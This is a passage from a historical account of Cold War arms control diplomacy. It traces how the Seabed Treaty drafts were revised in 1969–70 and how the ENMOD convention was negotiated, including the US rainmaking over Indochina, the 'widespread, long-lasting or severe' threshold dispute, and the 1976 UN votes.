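| Where the ban begins | 12 miles from the coast | 3 miles from the coast | 12 miles from the coast |
| Verification | Access to all installations, on a reciprocal basis | Observation and consultation | A "right to verify" without interfering, then consultation |
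| Amendments | No provision | Approval by a majority of parties | Approval by a majority, including every nuclear-armed party |
| Review conference | None | After five years | None |

The Soviet Union gave way on the scope of the ban, and the United States gave way on the width of the coastal zone. The verification article used the word the Soviet Union wanted but kept most of the substance of the American position. The Soviet Union also obtained a promise in the preamble to continue negotiating to exclude the seabed from the arms race. Smith had advised that Moscow would need a reference of this kind to its original position "as a face-saver".

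The hardest technical question was where to start measuring the 12 miles. States measure maritime zones from a baseline, which normally follows the coast at low tide but can also run across the mouth of a bay. The Soviet Union claimed the White Sea and other large areas as internal waters. American officials feared that it would make similar claims along almost its entire coast, which would exempt a great deal of seabed from the treaty. They proposed using the low-tide line for every state.

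Moscow did not accept this. The joint draft instead adopted the baseline rules of a 1958 convention on the territorial sea, to be applied "in accordance with international law". It did not specify what those rules meant for the disputed waters. Japan's delegate understood this to mean governments would have to settle such questions case by case.

#### What the NATO allies wanted

The allies' clearest request was for a 12-mile limit. Some also told American diplomats in Geneva and Brussels that the ban should be as broad as possible without harming the alliance's security. The State Department cited this view when it agreed to drop the word "fixed".

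They had little time to ask for anything else, because the State Department wanted its mission to circulate the American reply on Friday, 12 September, and hoped for approval the following Monday. Officials pointed out that the allies had already discussed the subject at length in the spring, and promised to consult them again before tabling a joint draft. Officials also expected West Germany to ask about the clause that opened the treaty to "all states", which would let East Germany join. The United States planned not to agree to table that clause until it had settled everything else with Moscow.

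Italy and the Netherlands, both NATO members, raised further objections in committee after seeing the joint draft, and these helped shape the revisions.

### Three revisions

The first joint draft and its three revisions differ mainly on the points below. The September 1970 wording is that of the final treaty.

| | 7 October 1969 | 30 October 1969 | 23 April 1970 | September 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
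| Coastal zone | "Maximum contiguous zone" of the 1958 convention | Ban also applies inside the zone, except to the coastal state | "Seabed zone" with a "twelve-mile outer limit"; seabed under territorial waters exempt | Unchanged |
| Disclaimer on maritime claims | Paragraph in Article II | Unchanged | Separate Article IV, which mentions territorial seas and continental shelves | Unchanged |
| Coastal-state rights | General respect for international law | Unchanged | "Due regard" for rights to the shelf's resources | Coastal states named among those entitled to join an investigation |
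| Help with verification | From another party | Unchanged | "Full or partial assistance" from another party | Also through UN procedures |
| Recourse to the UN | Not mentioned | Security Council | Security Council, which "may take action" | Unchanged |
| Further talks | Promise in the preamble | Unchanged | Unchanged | Binding promise in Article V |
| Amendments | Nuclear-armed parties have a veto | No veto | Unchanged | Unchanged |
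| Review conference | None | After five years | Unchanged | Unchanged |

#### 30 October 1969

The first revision closed a gap in the coastal zone that especially worried the Netherlands. The ban started 12 miles from the coast, but the Dutch government claimed a narrower territorial sea, and the draft did not clearly prevent another country from placing nuclear weapons between the two limits. Poland used the example of a state with a three-mile territorial sea, and Italy also wanted the coastal state's position made clear. A new paragraph in Article I applied the ban inside the zone to every state except the coastal state.

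Several delegations, including those of Canada, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia and Mongolia, wanted the treaty to mention the Security Council. Canada's delegate, George Ignatieff, conceded that states could already complain to the Council under the UN Charter, but thought that repeating the right in the treaty would reassure them. Mongolia wanted it understood that states would approach the Council as the body responsible for peace and security, and that the Council would not carry out inspections itself.

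Canada and Pakistan objected to the veto that the draft gave nuclear-armed parties over amendments. Ignatieff also criticised the lack of a review conference, because technology was changing quickly. Pakistan's delegate supported a review too, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969). Mongolia wanted any such conference to consider complete demilitarisation as well as the treaty's existing terms. The co-chairmen removed the veto and added a review conference, to be held after five years.

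With these changes, other governments helped to restore provisions that the United States had wanted but had failed to keep in its private talks with Moscow. The American draft in May had included a review conference and a majority rule for amendments. The September telegram shows that American officials agreed to drop the conference during the talks, and that they had proposed a paragraph to close the coastal gap. Leonard's description of the October draft indicates that this paragraph was missing from it.

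The co-chairmen left out two larger requests. Sweden proposed an article binding the parties to keep negotiating a broader ban. Canada wanted a detailed verification procedure, with notice to the coastal state, help through the UN Secretary-General and, as a last resort, access to a suspicious installation.

Leonard opposed much of the Canadian plan. He said that parties could already approach an installation closely under the freedom of the high seas and did not need to go inside. He also argued that special procedures for coastal states would complicate the negotiation and might restrict the movement of ships. Britain's Lord Chalfont supported the co-chairmen's draft on this point, arguing that no government would leave nuclear weapons on the ocean floor without guards, communications and regular maintenance. India's delegate asked how anyone could tell what an installation contained if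 its owner did not have to disclose its purpose or let anyone in. Pakistan added that only a few advanced countries could carry out verification.

#### 23 April 1970

The second revision, made after the General Assembly had sent the October text back to Geneva, was the most extensive. In February Alva Myrdal of Sweden suggested that the superpowers write the next version in an informal working group with the delegations that had made proposals, but the co-chairmen again prepared it between themselves. They took much of the wording from Canada, Argentina and Mexico.

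The new text made the treaty easier to read by stating in miles where the ban began. The October text had begun it beyond the "maximum contiguous zone", the 1958 convention's term for waters where a coastal state may enforce its customs and similar laws. Readers had to look up that convention to learn that the maximum was 12 miles. Ethiopia, India, Morocco, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United Arab Republic had asked the co-chairmen to state the width. Poland pointed out that countries that had not ratified the 1958 convention might object to a reference to it. The new text, in the State Department's *Telegram 1145 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, used the term "seabed zone" and gave it a "twelve-mile outer limit", but still relied on the convention for measuring the zone.

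The co-chairmen also changed who could put weapons inside the zone. Under the October wording, the exemption applied only to the coastal state, so an American nuclear weapon off Italy would have violated the treaty even if Italy had agreed to it. Italy had asked the co-chairmen to preserve a coastal state's right to make such agreements. The April text exempted the seabed beneath territorial waters altogether. This gave NATO back the option that American officials had tried to protect in May 1969, and gave the Warsaw Pact the same option.

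Under the October version, the treaty did not support or weaken any state's claims to waters or seabed off its coast. The new version moved this disclaimer to a separate article and added references to existing conventions, territorial seas, contiguous zones and continental shelves. The Argentine paper was probably the source of the changes to the zone and disclaimer, since the main Canadian proposals dealt with verification. Another new article provided that the treaty did not affect obligations under agreements creating nuclear-free zones. It probably came from Mexico, which had led the negotiations for such a zone in Latin America.

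Article III now set out verification in stages:

1. A party observes another party's activities without interfering with them.
2. If it still has reasonable doubts, the two governments consult.
3. If the doubts persist, they cooperate on further procedures "as may be agreed", which can include inspection.
4. If a serious question remains, a party may take it to the Security Council.

If nobody knows who owns an installation, the party with suspicions first asks other states, beginning with those in the region. If the owner still can't be identified, that party may inspect the installation and must invite the other states to take part.

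Leonard said that this article contained all of Canada's revised suggestions except the references to international procedures and the Secretary-General's help. In October he had argued that most of Canada's proposals were unnecessary. But the revised Canadian paper was already weaker than the original, as Nigeria's delegate complained, particularly on coastal states' rights over inspection on their continental shelves. Under the inspection clause, a government known to own an object had to agree to its inspection, so a state under suspicion could refuse. Inspection without such consent was possible only when no state admitted owning the object.

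The co-chairmen still did not accept Sweden's article on further talks. Leonard said the promise in the preamble was enough, and pointed out that the review conference would consider whether the parties were carrying out the preamble's purposes.

#### September 1970

The third revision added the article that Sweden had proposed eleven months earlier, but in weaker terms. Sweden had wanted the parties to negotiate towards "a more comprehensive prohibition" of military uses of the seabed. Article V commits them to negotiate in good faith on further measures to prevent an arms race there, but does not mention a ban on all military uses.

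Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Mongolia and Poland, all Soviet allies, had spoken in favour of Sweden's proposal almost from the start, which suggests that Moscow had little objection. The main resistance seems to have come from the United States, which did not want to negotiate about its listening systems.

Article V has not led to a broader ban. At the 1977 review conference, the American delegate said further negotiations limited to the seabed were not justified because an arms race there was unlikely. Romania complained that the parties had not kept their commitment, and the Netherlands regretted that nobody had provided information about new technology.

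The other September changes, which dealt with verification, closely match three concerns. *Preventing an arms race on the sea-bed* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 1975) lists them: rights over the continental shelf, a part in verification for coastal states, and international machinery. The final text protects rights to explore the continental shelf as well as to exploit it. It entitles coastal states in the region to join consultations and any further investigation, and requires the party that started the investigation to report the result to the other parties. It also allows a party to seek verification through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations.

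The last phrase came closest to what Canada, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands had wanted, but it created no procedure. Japan noted in 1977 that the treaty still did not define which procedures a state without its own means of verification could use. By then no party had invoked any of the stages after observation.

Other countries therefore had a large influence on verification, legal wording and the treaty's later development, but much less on its main bargain. None of the three revisions added a weapon to the ban or moved the 12-mile line.

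### Hopmann's study of the debates

To measure how this bargaining worked, the political scientist P. Terrence Hopmann (1974), in *Bargaining in Arms Control Negotiations*, divided the Geneva talks of 1969 and 1970 into four phases and classified what the delegates said. He grouped the delegations into blocs and compared how far they agreed on the issues under negotiation.

He measured bargaining behaviour in two main ways. One was the balance between soft strategies, such as making a concession, and hard ones, such as refusing to move. The other was the ratio of "task-oriented" to "affect-oriented" behaviour, or roughly how much delegates discussed the substance of the treaty relative to expressing feelings about one another. He expected more agreement when strategies were softer and when delegates concentrated on the task.

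Hopmann found both patterns in several of the four phases, but not all, and claimed only "limited support" for his hypotheses. His results also don't show whether softer bargaining led to agreement or whether delegates spoke more softly and spent more time on details because they already knew they were close to agreement.

His description of the negotiation as a whole is more useful. He found that the nuclear powers overcame their initial differences fairly quickly, and that bargaining between nuclear and non-nuclear states then took much longer. He suggested this division might become more common in arms control talks.

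The dates partly support him. The superpowers needed less than seven months to get from the first Soviet draft to a joint one, and almost eleven more to reach the final text. But disagreements between nuclear and non-nuclear states explain only part of that second period. Moscow took until April 1970 to accept changes that the State Department had proposed the previous autumn, so for several months other countries were waiting for the Soviet reply as well as bargaining with the superpowers.

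Hopmann's method could not easily show this. He studied only the proceedings in Geneva and deliberately excluded outside influences, such as the talks on strategic weapons that the superpowers began in November 1969. The co-chairmen also drafted much of the text in private meetings, which a count of committee speeches cannot measure.

### The vote and the treaty's members

The General Assembly approved the treaty on 7 December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. El Salvador and Peru voted against it, and Ecuador and France abstained. France's reasons were unrelated to those of the three Latin American countries.

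El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador probably objected to the treaty's effect on their maritime claims. All three claimed waters out to 200 miles, but the treaty gave a coastal state special rights only in the first 12 and let other parties observe activities on the seabed beyond that. A government that regarded the next 188 miles as its own could see this as permission for foreign navies to operate there. The three governments did not oppose nuclear arms control as such, since the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's report for 1969 lists all three among the states that had already ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America.

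The disclaimer in Article IV was meant to remove this objection. It seems to have been enough for Chile and Brazil, which also claimed 200 miles but did not vote against the treaty or abstain.

The treaty opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force on 18 May 1972. It now has more than 90 parties, but El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador have still not joined.

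## Environmental modification, 1972–1975: from rainmaking in war to identical drafts

The United States had already used weather modification in war when it began negotiating what became ENMOD. From 1966 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Indochina to make it rain on North Vietnamese supply routes. The operation became public in 1972, and a year later the Senate called for a ban. The Soviet Union proposed a broad treaty in 1974, but the text the two governments agreed on in 1975 was much narrower.

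### Rainmaking over Indochina

Cloud seeding works only on clouds that already hold enough moisture. An aircraft releases fine particles, such as silver iodide or lead iodide, and water freezes onto them until the crystals are heavy enough to fall as rain or snow.

The American aircraft flew from Thailand and seeded clouds over parts of Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam. According to the August 1974 *Paper Prepared by Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, the aim was to lengthen the rainy season and increase its rainfall. More rain would soften road surfaces, cause landslides and wash out river crossings.

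The Defense Department described the operation to a Senate subcommittee in a classified briefing in March 1974, and the Senate later published an unclassified account. The Carnegie Council's *Environmental War* reports that the department estimated rainfall was sometimes 30 per cent above average. This is weak evidence that seeding worked, because rainfall varies from year to year and nobody could know how much would have fallen without seeding. Guhin wrote that the programme seemed to have affected primitive roads, but that the results were "certainly limited and unquantifiable".

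Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, had told Congress that the United States had no programme to use the weather as a tactical weapon. On 3 July 1972 Seymour Hersh reported the rainmaking in The New York Times. That month the American government promised never to use climate modification for hostile purposes. The promise did not cover rainmaking, since climate modification means changing long-term conditions over a region, which nobody knew how to do. President Nixon had put off a decision on military uses of weather modification in May.

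### Pell's campaign and the Pentagon's resistance

Senator Claiborne Pell, who had supported a seabed treaty in 1967, was working on the subject before Hersh's article appeared. In December 1971 he called on the government to take the lead, and in 1972 he introduced a resolution, according to Juda's *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare* (1978). The Senate adopted a later version in July 1973 by 82 votes to 10, urging the government to seek an international ban on using any environmental or geophysical modification as a weapon, and on research for that purpose. Representatives Gilbert Gude and Donald Fraser sponsored a similar resolution in the House.

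The Defense Department resisted, leading the American effort at the UN environment conference in Stockholm in June 1972 to weaken a recommendation on activities that might affect the climate. Gude blamed this on the rainmaking in Vietnam. Juda compares the department's attitude with that of General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who argued in 1968 against banning nuclear weapons from the seabed because they might one day be useful there.

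In January 1974, six months after the Senate's vote, Kissinger ordered the Department of Defense to study the military uses of weather modification. Pell held hearings the same month. The study, which the State Department published as *Paper Prepared in the Department of Defense*, found that the armed forces had only two programmes in operation, both for clearing fog. They had no programmes to modify the oceans or cause earthquakes. The study nevertheless called continued research essential so that another country's advances would not surprise the United States.

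A second study, by several agencies, examined possible international limits and was finished in May. The agencies disagreed about what the United States should accept:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits.
- The Office of the Secretary of Defense favoured a ban on techniques with "long-term, widespread, or especially severe effects", which the Joint Chiefs could accept.
- The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile uses.

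In practice the last two positions differed mainly over rain and fog, because the Defense Department's version allowed armed forces to modify both locally. Guhin thought the military case for keeping these techniques was not very strong, but he recommended the Defense Department's version for the first talks with Moscow, because small operations would be hard to detect. He warned that critics would accuse Washington of banning "everything except the things we know how to do and have done".

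### The summit statement of July 1974

Declassified documents show that the Soviet government had raised the subject before the second of these studies was finished, although FAS presents the American approach to Moscow as a result of the studies. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from spring 1974, Gromyko asks Kissinger what he thinks of "our proposal". *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff* also describes the plan to announce talks at the summit as a Soviet suggestion. The Senate's resolution had started the American review, but the Soviet proposal required a decision by the summer.

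Gromyko argued that competition in this field could cost billions of dollars "with only doubtful results". Kissinger replied that his advisers saw no way to verify what other countries did with the weather. He also worried that the French foreign minister and the Chinese would accuse the superpowers of protecting each other while remaining free to use the techniques on everyone else.

The American agencies still disagreed when Nixon arrived in Moscow, so Kissinger could not promise a ban. On 1 July he looked for a word that would let the Soviets say they favoured a ban while the Americans did not "have to say anything", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. Gromyko objected to "restraint" because it sounded more like permission than prohibition. He also rejected "control", remarking that a country could control its weapons by multiplying them by five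 instead of ten.

They settled on "overcome the dangers" the next day. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 2 July shows that Kissinger and Gromyko both knew the phrase was ambiguous. The Russian text would use a word closer to "eliminate", and Gromyko promised not to interpret it in public. Kissinger said he would tell reporters, if they asked, that the negotiations would determine what "overcome" meant.

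Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, issued the statement on 3 July. They agreed to advocate "the most effective measures possible" against the dangers of military use and to hold talks that year. In the preamble, they warned that such use could have "widespread, long-lasting, and severe effects". This phrase described the danger, but American officials later used it to argue that a ban should cover only such effects.

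### The Soviet draft at the General Assembly

On 7 August, before the talks began, Gromyko asked Kurt Waldheim, by then the UN Secretary-General, to put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda. The Soviet delegation introduced a draft convention on 24 September, while Washington was still deciding what it wanted. The documents contain no explanation of why Moscow acted so soon.

Guhin saw that opposing the Soviet initiative would look inconsistent with the July statement. At a White House meeting on 28 August, the deputy defense secretary, William Clements, complained that the Pentagon did not understand Soviet capabilities or motives. Kissinger offered three explanations, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*. Moscow might have wanted something to sign at the summit, feared that American technology was ahead, or discovered something it wanted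 to stop others from developing. He thought one of the first two was more likely.

Kissinger also told the meeting that the bilateral talks were "a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN". He hoped to send the subject to a study group. The Assembly instead asked the Geneva disarmament committee to agree on the text of a convention as soon as possible. This partly suited the United States, which co-chaired the committee, but American officials had considered it too early to commit to a treaty.

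President Ford, who had succeeded Nixon in August, settled the agencies' dispute on 15 October. Kissinger told them in *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* that the American approach would follow the Defense Department's version, which became the basis of the threshold.

### Three rounds of talks

The first round took place in Moscow from 1 to 5 November 1974. Thomas Davies of the American arms control agency and the Soviet scientist E. K. Fedorov led the two delegations. Their joint press statement, in Stoessel's *Telegram 16802 From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, said only that the exchange had been useful and would continue in Washington.

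The American government gave its NATO allies a fuller account in January, in the State Department's *Telegram 178 From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* (1975). The Soviet delegation had repeatedly pressed the Americans to accept the Assembly draft or produce their own. It wanted a detailed list of banned activities and a ban on research and development. The Americans refused to work from the Soviet draft and said it was too early to consider a convention. They suggested limiting any ban to military techniques that could have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The July statement had used "and" instead of "or", so under the new wording any one of the three kinds of effect would be enough.

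The Americans opposed a ban on research because much of the work had both civilian and military uses, and nobody could reliably verify what it was for. In case the Soviet side raised rainmaking, the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group*, written in September, advised them to say that its effects were short-lived and that a few aircraft could do it undetected. The Joint Chiefs also objected that the United States would be giving up a capability without knowing what the Soviet Union was giving up. The arms control agency doubted that such detailed discussions were wise, because they might make armed forces more interested in the techniques.

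The second round was held in Washington from 24 February to 5 March 1975. This time the Americans presented a draft convention, although their government had still not decided whether it wanted one. The head of the Soviet delegation implied that Moscow would submit its Assembly draft in Geneva whatever happened in the talks, according to the State Department's *Telegram 46628 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1975). The Americans would then have been in much the same position as in spring 1969, when the only seabed draft before the committee was a Soviet one.

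The two delegations met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 June, and by August they had agreed on a common text that included the American threshold.

### What narrowed between 1974 and 1975

| | Soviet Assembly draft, 1974 | Agreed draft, August 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned purposes | Military purposes, and any others that would threaten international security or people's health and well-being | "Military or any other hostile use" to cause destruction, damage or injury |
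| Minimum effect | None | "Widespread, long-lasting or severe" |
| How it describes the techniques | A detailed list of banned activities | A general definition, with examples of effects |
| Research and development | Banned for these purposes | Not banned |

The threshold was the most important change. The agreed draft says the techniques might cause effects such as changes in clouds and precipitation, but a state would break the treaty only if the effects were large, lasting or serious enough. Joseph Martin, the American delegate in Geneva, defended the threshold by arguing that the treaty should concentrate on the gravest dangers and that smaller operations were harder to verify. Other governments challenged it in 1976.

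The text left out research, which made it narrower than both the Senate's resolution and the Soviet draft. On this point, the Senate had been closer to the Soviet position than to that of its own government.

The banned purposes changed less than the new wording suggests. In November the Soviet delegation had explained that its wording covered hostile acts outside a declared war, but not the incidental effects of civilian projects. The phrase "any other hostile use" still covered hostile acts outside a declared war. Martin told the committee that the ban would apply even if a state used no other weapons and conducted no other military operation.

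The agreed text protected only states that joined the treaty, so parties could still use the techniques against other countries. Kissinger had expected a similar criticism from France and China.

Why Moscow gave up so much is unclear. Its delegate in Geneva, Alexei Roshchin, offered no explanation when he presented the new text. In the seabed talks, the Soviet government had also proposed a much broader ban and then accepted a narrower one to reach agreement with Washington, and it may have done the same here. Gromyko had told Kissinger in the spring of 1974 that he did not care what form an agreement took.

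### Why there were two documents

The superpowers submitted their identical drafts on 21 August 1975, a week before the end of the committee's summer session. They left blanks for the depositary, the number of ratifications needed and the number of acceptances needed for an amendment.

The two delegates gave different accounts of where the text had come from. Roshchin traced it to the Soviet proposal at the General Assembly. Martin mentioned the Assembly's discussions and the July 1974 statement, but not the Soviet draft. Neither referred to Indochina. Martin explained the threshold in Article I at some length, whereas Roshchin said the article's meaning was "quite obvious".

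India's delegate, Mishra, said he could not compare a draft in English with one in Russian, and asked whether this was really "a joint initiative". Roshchin replied that the texts were identical and equally authentic, and that each delegation had submitted the text in its own language, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Eighty-Fourth Meeting* (1975). Neither he nor Martin said why the two delegations had not submitted a single document.

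Habit is a better explanation than language for why the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts. They had done the same with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons convention. Language can hardly have been the reason, since they had sponsored a joint seabed draft in 1969, though that was the less usual form.

Separate documents may also have helped each government claim credit. The Soviet Union could present the draft as the result of its initiative at the Assembly, and the United States could sponsor it without appearing to endorse the earlier Soviet text, which it had refused to discuss as a starting point. This explanation fits the two speeches, but no document from either government confirms it.

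The distinction meant little to the rest of the committee. East Germany's delegate welcomed the two papers that afternoon as "a joint draft".

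## Environmental modification, 1976: the threshold dispute and a divided vote

The other members of the Geneva disarmament committee had a year to change the identical drafts of August 1975. They added a committee of experts, review conferences and a duty to share scientific information, but they could not remove the threshold from Article I. Argentina and Mexico refused to accept the revised text, but the General Assembly approved it in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions.

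### What the three words mean

Article I bans the hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". The committee defined each term in an understanding, which the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament printed in its report for 1976:

- "Widespread" means covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means lasting for months, or about a season.
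- "Severe" means seriously or significantly disrupting or harming people's lives, natural or economic resources, or other assets.

An effect has to meet only one of these tests. A one-day storm over 500 square kilometres would be widespread, and a flood that killed many people in a single village would be severe.

The definitions changed during the year. Juda notes that in January Thomas Davies, who had led the American side in the bilateral talks, told a Senate committee that "long-lasting" meant perhaps a week. By spring the American delegation in Geneva defined it as a season, which narrowed the ban. The definition of "severe" became broader. The Americans first said that it required "very serious damage or injury", but the final wording requires only serious or significant harm.

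They also explained that a state could not escape the ban by dividing an attack into small operations. Damage that affected several hundred square kilometres at about the same time would count as widespread, even if it had built up over months or years.

Britain, West Germany and several other countries had wanted definitions, perhaps in an annex to the convention. Pakistan doubted that an understanding outside the treaty would be effective, while West Germany regarded it as an authentic interpretation. Brazil preferred to keep the definitions out of the treaty because it found them unsatisfactory.

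The committee specified that the definitions apply only to this convention. Another conference in Geneva was then updating the laws of war and planned to use similar terms to protect the environment from weapons of any kind. Its draft joined the three terms with "and", so damage would have to meet all of them.

### Two weeks of rain over one valley

Suppose two parties to the convention are at war. One seeds the clouds over a valley 30 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide, hoping that two weeks of heavy rain will wash out the other's supply roads.

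The valley covers 150 square kilometres, probably too little to count as widespread, and two weeks is much less than a season. The campaign would therefore violate Article I only if its effects were severe. A flood that drowned villagers or destroyed the harvest would clearly qualify, but a few days of muddy roads probably would not. Harm to roads does count, since the American delegation said that "destruction, damage or injury" included harm to transport and to military forces.

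The understanding on Article II points to a stricter answer. It lists phenomena that environmental modification could cause, including earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in weather patterns, with clouds and precipitation given as examples. Under the understanding, hostile use of a technique to produce any of these phenomena would have, or could reasonably be expected to have, effects above the threshold. If two weeks of artificial rain is a change in weather patterns, the campaign is illegal no matter how little damage it does.

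American statements support both answers. In the spring the delegation said that rainmaking might not reasonably be expected to cause the specified effects. In September its head, Joseph Martin, told the committee that hostile use to produce any listed phenomenon would violate Article I, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Seventh Meeting* (1976). In November he told the General Assembly that the convention "absolutely prohibited" such use, in a speech reprinted in the Department of State Bulletin's *United States Discusses Disarmament Issues in U.N. General Assembly Debate* (1977).

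The later statements deserve more weight because Martin made them about the final text. On that reading, the convention forbids the campaign. The attacker could still argue that two wet weeks in one valley are weather and not "a change in weather patterns", a phrase that neither understanding defines.

A campaign on the scale of the American rainmaking over Indochina would be easier to judge. If that rainmaking had worked as intended, its effects would have exceeded the limits on both area and duration.

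### Does a threshold permit what falls below it?

Mexico made the most forceful objection by rewriting Article I as a permission. In its version, each party would be "entitled to use environmental modification techniques for military or other hostile purposes" against another party, provided that the effects were not widespread, long-lasting or severe. Mexico considered this legally equivalent to the article as drafted. It called the original Soviet draft, which had no threshold, far superior, and warned that the first treaty on a new subject would set a precedent for later law.

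Martin denied that the treaty was a licence for small attacks but conceded that the threshold "obviously means that such use would not be illegal".

Mexico's version went too far in one respect, since a state does not gain a right to do something just because one treaty does not forbid it. The UN Charter and the laws of war would still apply to a small environmental attack. But Martin's concession shows that Mexico was right about the convention itself.

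The Americans also argued that the threshold would prevent both quarrels over trivial incidents and accusations that nobody could prove, and India agreed. Argentina replied that parties could settle minor complaints by consulting each other. It also pointed out that the biological weapons convention had no threshold, although compliance with it was hard to verify. The Netherlands, an American ally, preferred a total ban for similar reasons. A threshold can make violations harder to prove, since the accuser has to show how large the effects were as well as who caused them.

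Martin also argued that the threshold would deter small attacks because nobody could control these techniques precisely, so a state that aimed for effects just below the limit would risk exceeding it. This is persuasive for an artificial earthquake or hurricane, but much less so for cloud seeding, the technique that armed forces had used, because its effects were usually small.

The Soviet delegation had to defend a threshold that was missing from its own 1974 draft. It acknowledged that the threshold came from reconciling Soviet and American views, and said that effects above it were the main danger. The Soviet delegate, Likhatchev, claimed in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1976) that Article I and its understanding "practically exclude the possibilities of hostile modification of the environment". East Germany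 and Poland said that they preferred the original Soviet draft, or parts of it, but supported the compromise.

Mexico also objected to partial bans in general, saying they encouraged research into whatever they left legal. It cited the 1963 test ban, after which the number of nuclear tests rose sharply. The comparison is weak because the nuclear powers already depended on the weapons they were testing, and the ban still allowed them to test underground. No armed force depended on environmental modification in the same way.

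### What the working group changed

The committee's working group met 29 times between 2 July and 1 September 1976. The table shows what happened to the main proposals.

| Proposal | Some of its supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the threshold | Argentina, Mexico, Egypt, Yugoslavia | Refused |
| Define the threshold | Britain, West Germany, Sweden, Japan | Accepted, in an understanding |
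| Ban threats as well as use | Sweden, Japan, Egypt, Pakistan | Refused |
| Ban preparation or research | Netherlands, Hungary, Argentina | Refused |
| Protect all states, not only parties | Netherlands, Iran, Japan, Mexico | Refused |
| Promote peaceful uses | Argentina, Egypt, Yugoslavia | Accepted in part, in Article III |
| Make states liable for damage from peaceful uses | Italy, Egypt | Refused |
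| Establish the facts before a case reaches the Security Council | Sweden, Netherlands, West Germany | Accepted in part, in Article V |
| Prevent a veto of investigations | Sweden | Refused |
| Hold review conferences | Canada, Netherlands, India, Romania | Accepted, in Article VIII |

The superpowers gave reasons for most of their refusals. They argued that a ban on use already covered threats. The Americans said that a ban on research would be unrealistic, and Canada agreed because the same techniques had both peaceful and military uses. The Soviet delegation opposed protecting countries outside the convention, arguing that they would have no reason to join if they gained its benefits while remaining free to attack the parties. Iran favoured the wider protection but admitted that including it might lead many governments to ratify with reservations.

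The group also moved the list of examples out of Article II. Sweden thought the list would distract from more serious developments. West Germany objected that earthquakes and tsunamis were not feasible weapons, whereas diverting rivers was feasible but missing from the list. The members considered an annex but could not agree on its legal status, so they put the list in an understanding instead. The understanding makes clear that the list is not exhaustive. The Netherlands had complained that the draft did not place every example above the threshold, and the new assumption about hostile use met this objection.

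Article III now required parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific information on peaceful uses of environmental modification. Parties that were able to contribute to international cooperation on the environment also had to do so, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. An understanding added that the convention does not settle whether any particular peaceful use is lawful.

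The fourth understanding allowed review conferences to consider amendments. The first conference, due five years after the convention entered into force, had to examine how effective the ban in Article I was. The text requires only a review, but Romania took this as a commitment to negotiate on the techniques below the threshold.

Mexico dismissed the changes as "merely cosmetic". That is fair as a description of the ban, but not of the complaints procedure.

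### Complaints and the veto

Under the 1975 drafts, a party that suspected a violation could consult the other government and then complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union pointed out that the seabed and biological weapons treaties had the same procedure. Sweden had objected to it in the biological weapons treaty too, because any of the Council's five permanent members could veto an investigation of itself or an ally. The Netherlands added that a country would hesitate to complain without conclusive evidence, which it could hardly obtain without an investigation.

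Sweden proposed treating the decision to investigate as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. The Netherlands wanted the Secretary-General to establish the facts first, with help from experts and a committee of parties. The Soviet delegation rejected a role for the Secretary-General because the questions were political as well as technical. It later said it could accept a committee of experts that only assisted consultation.

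Article V and its annex create such a committee. The procedure works as follows:

1. Any party may ask for the committee, and the Secretary-General, as depositary, must convene it within a month.
2. Every party may appoint an expert. The Secretary-General or a representative takes the chair.
3. The experts may request information from states and international organisations. They do not vote on matters of substance.
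4. The committee sends a summary of its factual findings, including all the views it has heard, to the Secretary-General, who distributes it to every party.
5. Any party with reason to believe that another has broken the convention may complain to the Security Council, which may investigate.

The accused state cannot stop the committee from meeting or its summary from reaching the other parties. This was an advance on the Seabed Treaty, which refers to international procedures but does not create any. But the experts have no right to enter a country, and because they cannot vote, their summary may contain two opposing accounts of the facts. The Security Council veto also remained. It can even block the duty to help a victim, because that duty begins only after the Council decides that a violation has harmed the victim or is likely to do so.

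Italy's delegate called the committee "basically weak" and doubted that it would affect the Council's decisions. West Germany considered the new procedure an indispensable improvement but not a model for later treaties.

### The rival resolutions

The Geneva committee sent the text to the General Assembly on 3 September without a consensus in its favour. Argentina said it could not accept the draft. The working group had finished only two days earlier, so several other delegations, including those of India, Pakistan and Yugoslavia, were still waiting for instructions from their governments when they let the draft go forward.

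The First Committee then had two competing resolutions before it. Finland introduced one on 5 November for a group that included Canada, Japan, East Germany and Britain. It commended the convention and asked the Secretary-General to open it for signature. The other, which Mexico introduced on 9 November, would have sent the text back to Geneva for another year of negotiation. Ten of its twelve sponsors were Latin American or Caribbean countries.

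Both groups softened their proposals. Mexico's revised resolution no longer sent the text back but asked governments for comments by 30 June 1977 and postponed the decision to the Assembly's next session. Nigeria persuaded Finland's group to replace "commends" with "refers", so that the Assembly would pass the convention to governments "for their consideration, signature and ratification" without praising it. Martin opposed reopening the text, which he called "an intricate cloth of compromises" that would unravel if anyone pulled out one strand.

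Three votes on 3 December settled the matter, according to the United Nations' *Report of the First Committee* (1976):

| Motion | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
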